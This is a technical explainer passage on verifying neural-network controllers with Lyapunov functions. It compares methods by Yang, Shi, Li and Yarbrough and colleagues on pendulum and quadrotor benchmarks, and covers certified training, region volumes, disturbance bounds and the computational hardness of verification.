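For the pendulum, the torque limit matters as much as the box. Gravity's torque is largest when the pendulum is horizontal, at mgl (mass times gravitational acceleration times length). Earlier groups had let the motor apply up to 8.15 times that torque. Yang and colleagues used the same limit for the state-feedback result in the table, to keep the comparison fair, and also certified a controller with a limit of 1.02 mgl.

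For the output-feedback pendulum, Yang and colleagues limited the motor's torque to mgl/3, which can hold the pendulum still only within about 19 degrees of upright. If the pendulum is at rest beyond that angle, it falls and leaves the box, which ends at 72 degrees. S can therefore include angles beyond about 19 degrees only if the pendulum is already swinging back up. With a limit of 1.36 mgl, they could certify controllers over larger boxes, up to 126 degrees from upright with a quadratic V and 180 degrees with a neural one.

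### Comparisons with earlier methods

For the state-feedback pendulum and the path-tracking vehicle, Yang and colleagues certified a region that contained those of Chang and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues, and was clearly larger. Part of the difference comes from the regions each group chose to check. For the pendulum, Chang and colleagues used a disc of radius 6, which covers a fifth of the square that Yang and colleagues used, and Zhou and colleagues used a disc of radius 4. The comparison with Wu and colleagues is the most informative, because both groups used the same square and Yang and colleagues compared against the best model that Wu and colleagues had released.

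For the state-feedback quadrotor, Yang and colleagues compared their controller with an LQR controller clamped to the same kind of limits and certified with LQR's own quadratic V. They plotted both certified regions in two-dimensional slices through the six-dimensional state space. The slices cover only a few pairs of coordinates, so two regions can look similar in all of them and still differ greatly in volume.

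To test how much the new stability condition mattered, they also trained controllers for both quadrotors under the old condition, which requires V to decrease over all of B. PGD always found violations, so no model was worth giving to the verifier. Under the new condition, training for the lidar quadrotor quickly reached a point where PGD found no violations.

One corner of the state-feedback quadrotor's box suggests why the old condition is hard to meet. There, the quadrotor is on its side, 0.75 m too low and falling at 4 m/s. Its rotors push sideways, so they cannot slow the fall until it has turned back towards upright. The old condition requires V to decrease even during that step. Under the new one, training can leave the corner out of S. A failed search does not prove that no suitable controller and V exist under the old condition. But this test changed only the condition, so it is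 better evidence that the new condition helps than the timing comparisons with Wu and colleagues are.

### What the proofs assume

In their proofs, Yang and colleagues assume that the equations f and h are known exactly. They allow uncertainty only in the initial conditions. The system may start anywhere in S, and the observer may start with a wrong estimate. The proofs don't account for wind, sensor noise or error in the quadrotor's mass, and all the demonstrations are simulations. The proofs also cover the system only at the instants when the controller acts, because f gives the state at the next time step and not in between.

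The guarantee is also harder to use with output feedback, because whether a starting point lies in S depends on the estimation error, which the controller cannot observe. For the lidar quadrotor, an operator would need some other reason to believe that the first height estimate is within 5 cm of the true height.

In simulation, the controllers often work far beyond what the proofs cover. Yang and colleagues show the lidar quadrotor recovering from an initial height estimate half a metre off, ten times the largest error the box allows. It also reached the right height from most of the starting states they tried within the box, including many outside S.

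Yang and colleagues told MIT for *Creating and verifying stable AI-controlled systems in a rigorous and flexible way* (2024), a news article about the paper, that they wanted to handle more dimensions, sensors such as cameras, and disturbances such as a gust of wind hitting a drone. They also hoped to minimise the time and distance a robot needs for a task, and to extend the method to humanoids and other machines that touch their surroundings. Sicun Gao, who co-wrote *Neural Lyapunov Control* but was not involved in this work, told MIT that scalability was "the key bottleneck" and that the improvement was impressive.

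### Adding disturbances

In 2026, Li and colleagues extended the stability condition to bounded disturbances. The next state now depends on a disturbance w, such as a wind force, as well as on x. The user chooses a function ψ(w) that limits how much the disturbance may add to V in one step, and a number ν that ψ(w) never exceeds. For every x in S and every allowed w, the next state must lie in B and satisfy

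V(x⁺) ≤ (1−κ)V(x) + ψ(w).

If ν is at most κρ, the state can never leave S. V starts each step at no more than ρ, so it ends the step at no more than (1−κ)ρ + ν, which is at most ρ. Applying the inequality t times gives

V(x(t)) ≤ (1−κ)^t V(x(0)) + ν/κ.

The state therefore might not converge to the target, but V eventually falls to about ν/κ or lower. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, that level is 0.2 when ν = 0.02. When ν = 0.1, it is 1, equal to ρ, so the theorem guarantees only that the state stays in S.

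α,β-CROWN can check this condition by treating w as an additional input, but each component of w adds a dimension to the box. A sideways wind would raise the state-feedback quadrotor from six dimensions to seven. Independent noise on each lidar ray would raise the output-feedback quadrotor from eight to fourteen, when eight already took 8.9 hours.

In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) certified a pendulum controller with a similar condition. They too trained on violations found by PGD and then ran α,β-CROWN. In the first experiment, an unknown torque of up to a tenth of the motor's limit could push the pendulum at every step. Training took 6 minutes and verification took 26. In the second, the torque on the pendulum could differ from the commanded torque by up to 25%, and verification took 96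 minutes.

In the first experiment, their certified region was 78 times as large as the one from a convex-optimisation method that replaces each nonlinearity with quadratic bounds. Most of this gain came from the verifier. When Junnarkar and colleagues applied α,β-CROWN to the same controller and V that the older method had used, the region was 51 times as large as the older method's. Training then enlarged it by a factor of 1.5.

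For a quadrotor, the disturbances in such proofs are still tiny. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* proves that a six-state planar quadrotor in a sideways wind eventually stays near its target. The wind could accelerate the quadrotor by at most 0.003 m/s², about 0.03% of gravitational acceleration. The paper's own verifier checked the decrease condition in about 506 seconds. Neither this experiment nor those on the pendulum included sensor noise.

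## Larger certified regions, rival verifiers and remaining limits, 2024 to 2026

Shi and colleagues attributed the lidar quadrotor's 8.9-hour verification to training that never used the verifier's bounds. Such training would not have tightened the bound on the function g in the earlier example. PGD would find nothing to correct because g is never below 0.1, but the verifier's first bound of −0.4 was too loose to prove anything.

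### Training on the verifier's bounds

Shi and colleagues' certified training method lowers the bounds themselves. For any box of states, bound propagation computes an upper bound ḡ on the violation throughout the box. If ḡ is zero or less, the stability condition holds everywhere in the box. Every step in computing ḡ is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the networks to reduce it.

A single bound over all of B would be far too loose, so the training also splits B as it goes:

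1. The program cuts B into a grid of boxes, 46,336 of them for the state-feedback quadrotor.
2. It computes ḡ for each box and adjusts the networks to bring the positive values down.
3. After each pass through the boxes, it halves every box whose ḡ is still positive. It tries a cut along each dimension and keeps the one that gives the two halves the lowest combined loss.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, so the hardest parts of B end up with the smallest boxes.

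The loss is

L = average over boxes of [ReLU(ḡ + ε) + λ ReLU(g_PGD + ε)] + L_extra,

where g_PGD is the worst violation that PGD finds in the box, ε is a safety margin of 10⁻⁴, and λ, also 10⁻⁴, gives the PGD term a small weight. L_extra stops the certified region S from shrinking to nothing. It applies whenever too few randomly drawn states lie in S, and it penalises high values of V at the states outside. Unlike the 2024 loss, it needs no LQR solution to suggest which states S should contain.

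Training for the state-feedback quadrotor ended with 29 million boxes, and the bounds proved the condition on 95.6% of them. α,β-CROWN still has to split the rest. Shi and colleagues give it the boxes from training, because it would otherwise start from the whole of B and probably split it differently. These boxes still cover B without gaps, because each split replaces a box with its two halves.

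The table's third and fourth columns give verification times with and without the handed-over boxes. The region's share of B follows from the volumes Shi and colleagues report.

| System | Dimensions | With boxes | Without | S as share of B | Boxes visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 1.8 s | 12.4 s | 88% | 12 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 2.7 s | 68 s | 8.4% | 17,940 |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 5.3 s | 48.8 s | 52% | 134,187 |
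| PVTOL | 6 | 16 s | 109 s | 0.9% | 41 million |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 49 s | 144 s | 1.0% | 154 million |
| Planar quadrotor, lidar | 8 | 0.8 hours | over 12 hours | 0.11% | 2.7 billion |

The PVTOL result was an addition, since Wu and colleagues' corrected code could not train a controller for that aircraft. For the state-feedback quadrotor, verification was 80 times as fast as in 2024 and the certified region was 16 times as large. Most of the speedup came from the training, because verification time had already fallen to 144 seconds without the handed-over boxes. The lidar quadrotor's region was 164 times as large as in 2024. Its verification produced a proof in 0.8 hours with the boxes, but none in 12 hours without them.

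Certified training moves some of the work from verification into training. The state-feedback quadrotor needed 1.5 hours of training instead of 8 minutes, so the whole process took slightly longer than in 2024 (1.51 hours, up from 1.24). Total time fell substantially only for the lidar quadrotor, the largest system, from 9 hours to 2.8.

The comparison with 2024 is most direct for the lidar quadrotor, because both papers list the same box, although Shi and colleagues describe four lidar rays and Yang and colleagues six. For the state-feedback quadrotor, Shi and colleagues list tilts of up to 180 degrees and Yang and colleagues up to 90. This doubles the volume of Shi and colleagues' box and may account for some of the 16-fold gain. The listed boxes also differ for the output-feedback pendulum. Shi and colleagues report a region of volume 6.26 for the 2024 model, but the box in Yang and colleagues'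 main result has a volume of only about 2.5, so Shi and colleagues must have measured a model trained on a larger box.

### What the volumes mean

The 2024 paper showed its regions only as two-dimensional slices, but Shi and colleagues measured their volumes. The pendulum region fills about 41% of its box (a volume of 239 out of 576). The lidar quadrotor region fills about seven millionths of its box (6.7 × 10⁻⁹ out of about 1.0 × 10⁻³).

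However, the 164-fold gain in volume corresponds to less than a doubling in each of the eight dimensions. A smaller box with sides 22.6% as long would have the same seven millionths of the volume, because 0.226⁸ is about 0.000007. By the same measure, Shi and colleagues' region corresponds to sides 43% as long.

The lidar quadrotor's level sets are ellipsoids, and an ellipsoid inside the box can fill at most 1.6% of it. An ellipsoid with the box's proportions would reach 38% of the way from the target to each face at the 2024 volume, and 72% at the later volume. The real regions are probably longer in some directions and shorter in others.

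The effect of extra dimensions is clearer in the number of boxes visited. Training left about 1.3 million unproved boxes for the six-dimensional state-feedback quadrotor and 1.2 million for the eight-dimensional lidar quadrotor. For each unproved box, α,β-CROWN then visited about 120 boxes in the six-dimensional system and over 2,000 in the eight-dimensional one. Some of that increase may come from the observer and the lidar equations, which make the function itself harder to bound.

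### Letting the box grow

A region certified this way cannot be larger than the box B, which the user chooses before training. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) instead enlarged the box during training. They worked in continuous time and trained V to resemble a function W that marks the exact edge of the region of attraction.

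Zubov's theorem describes such a function. W is 0 at the target and lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region. It approaches 1 at the region's edge, and along every trajectory it changes at the rate

Ẇ = −Ψ(x)(1 − W),

where Ψ is positive away from the target. The region of attraction is then exactly the set where W is below 1. Tedrake's example, ẋ = −x + x³, has a simple solution, W = x² with Ψ = 2x². Its rate of change is −2x² + 2x⁴ = −2x²(1 − x²), as required, and W reaches 1 at ±1, where the region ends.

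No such formula exists for a neural controller, so Li and colleagues penalise departures from Zubov's equation during the first stage of training. They also use short simulations to estimate what W should be. They use PGD to choose one batch of training states inside the current estimate of the region and another where V is close to 1. Random samples would rarely land inside, since the final cart-pole region fills less than 1% of its box. Periodically, the program simulates trajectories from inside the estimate and expands the box to include the farthest states that converging trajectories reach. For the strong-motor pendulum, the box grew from ±1 radian and ±2 radians per second to ±30 radians and ±120 radians per second.

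The second stage is ordinary counterexample-guided training. On the cart-pole, Li and colleagues could not get a proof when they left out either stage, or when they kept both but sampled at random.

Their V is never exactly zero at the target, so they instead choose two levels c₁ < c₂ and prove that V falls wherever it lies between them, and that no trajectory with V ≤ c₂ can cross the edge of the box. Every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ then enters the set where V ≤ c₁ and stays there. The proof does not show that the state converges to the target within this inner set, which held less than 0.1% of the region's volume in the systems they fully verified.

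The method also avoids bisection by moving a level whenever the verifier finds a violation near it, so that the violation is excluded. Verification then continues, and the boxes already proved remain valid because the new condition covers fewer states. Verifying each two-state system took 3 to 4 seconds, compared with 2 minutes to 11 hours for dReal.

Li and colleagues retrained the 2024 method and Shi and colleagues' method five times each where they could, and compared the average volumes:

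| System | States | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Support for Li and colleagues' region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 70.6 | 488 | 2,946 | Proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | 0.93 | 306 | Proof, 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 2.3 | 44.5 | 6.6 million | PGD found no violations |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | – | – | 1.2 billion | Simulations only |

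The claim in the paper's abstract that regions can be 150,000 times larger comes from the quadrotor figure, but nobody has certified that region. Li and colleagues proved only that the quadrotor's state can never leave the smaller set where V ≤ 0.2, and the proof took 58 hours. Continuous time makes the proof harder because the verifier must bound the product of V's gradient and the system dynamics, and linear bounds approximate products poorly.

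The gains on the pendulum and the cart-pole are proved, but the older methods could only certify states inside their smaller boxes. The new pendulum region is five times as large as the entire 2024 box, and Li and colleagues did not test the older methods on the enlarged boxes. The pendulum volumes also count some physical states more than once, because angles a full turn apart are the same position. The new range of 30 radians in each direction covers more than nine full turns, and the 2024 box already covered nearly four.

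Results also vary between training runs. The 2024 method averaged 70.6 on the pendulum in these five runs, but Shi and colleagues measured 239 for a model trained with the same method.

Li and colleagues compared their method with discrete-time ones because they had found a flaw in two continuous-time alternatives. In Chang and colleagues' code for the path-following vehicle, the controller did not output the steering needed to stay on the path, so the target was not an equilibrium.

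### Splitting V into linear pieces

In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) returned to the piecewise-linear networks that Dai and colleagues had used, but kept the system's true dynamics. A ReLU network divides the state space into polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, and is linear plus a constant on each. Hyperlyve finds all the polytopes by starting in one and repeatedly crossing sides into neighboring ones. The next layer can subdivide each polytope made by one layer independently of the others, so many processor cores can share the work.

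Checking a single piece is much simpler than checking the whole function because V is linear on each piece. Its minimum over a piece is at a corner, so Hyperlyve checks that V is positive by evaluating it at the corners. The gradient of V on each piece is a constant vector a, so V changes at the rate a·f(x), and Hyperlyve only needs to bound the physics f. It does this with branch-and-bound and the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN. Linear programs tighten the bounds where a piece's slanted sides do not fit a box. Hyperlyve leaves out only a cube around the target that extends 10⁻⁶ in each direction.

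Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with α,β-CROWN and with Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition. All three checked the same valid Lyapunov functions, with a one-hour limit. Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor, and the other two had a GPU.

| System | States | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, neural controller | 2 | 14.7 s | 6.9 s | 6.5 s |
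| Lorenz system | 3 | 32.7 s | 8.4 s | 11.7 s |
| Two-link arm, neural controller | 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 143 s |
| Epidemic model | 6 | 21.8 s | over 1 hour | 3.4 s |
| Epidemic model | 7–10 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.2–3.3 s |

The epidemic model tracks the infected share of up to ten connected groups and has no controller. In ten dimensions, its V had only 107 pieces, compared with 3,010 for the four-dimensional arm. This helps explain why, including training, the epidemic model took 77 seconds and the arm took 53 minutes.

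Hyperlyve also returns more violations when V is not yet valid. In an early training round for the Lorenz system, all three programs found a first violation in about two seconds. Hyperlyve found 221 within 12 seconds, one for each piece where V failed, and all of them could go into the next training round.

This comparison does not show that Hyperlyve would beat α,β-CROWN on the 2024 problems. Hyperlyve handles only continuous time, where the decrease condition depends on V near a single state. In discrete time, the condition compares V at x and x⁺, which may lie in different pieces, so a constant gradient within each piece no longer simplifies it. Hyperlyve also cannot train controllers, so Yarbrough and colleagues gave it controllers trained in advance. The networks for V had at most 48 neurons. Hyperlyve can list 6.4 million pieces for an eight-input network in under 16 minutes, far more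 pieces than these tests needed, but it would then have to check the system's dynamics on each one.

There is also a problem with what Hyperlyve proves. Yarbrough and colleagues say that it certifies stability throughout the box, but none of its tests checks that trajectories stay there. One of their own examples is

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂

on the square from −10 to 10. At (9, 9), x₁ is growing at a rate of 72, so the state soon leaves the square. Solving the equations shows that x₁ climbs to about 2,981 before it returns. This system does converge from every starting state, but a V checked only on the square cannot prove it. In general, Hyperlyve's tests prove convergence only from level sets of V that lie inside the box, which is the restriction that Yang and colleagues removed in 2024. The epidemic model escapes the problem if its box covers all shares from 0 to 1, because its equations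 keep the shares in that range.

### Why no verifier can always be fast

Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking a piecewise-linear V is co-NP-complete, both for positivity and for the decrease condition. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, which here is a state where V fails. Co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Unless P = NP, every method for solving them takes more than polynomial time on some inputs.

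For positivity, the proof relies on an earlier result that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an output of zero or less somewhere in a region. For the decrease condition, it starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a quadratic function G is zero or more anywhere in a polytope. The proof uses an f whose components g₁, …, g_p sum to G and a V whose gradient on the polytope is (1, …, 1). V then changes at the rate G on the polytope, so the decrease condition fails there exactly when G is zero or more at some point.

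This second argument deals with one piece of V but does not show how to build the rest of V and f so that no other piece has a violation. Without that, a "no" answer for the whole of V would not settle the question about G.

Particular systems can still be checked quickly despite worst-case hardness, as the epidemic model shows. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* proves that, for one class of systems, neural Lyapunov functions can certify regions arbitrarily close to the full region of attraction, so the networks' ability to represent a good V is not necessarily the obstacle. The theorem does not cover how to train such a network or how long verification would take.

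Training becomes unreliable in higher dimensions. Li and colleagues simulated more than a million trajectories for the 12-state quadrotor and all converged, but longer PGD searches often still found violations after lengthy training. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on the networks' neurons as well as on the states, because the number of boxes grows quickly with dimension. Yarbrough and colleagues propose extending α,β-CROWN to accept polytopes, which would let it work directly on the pieces of V.
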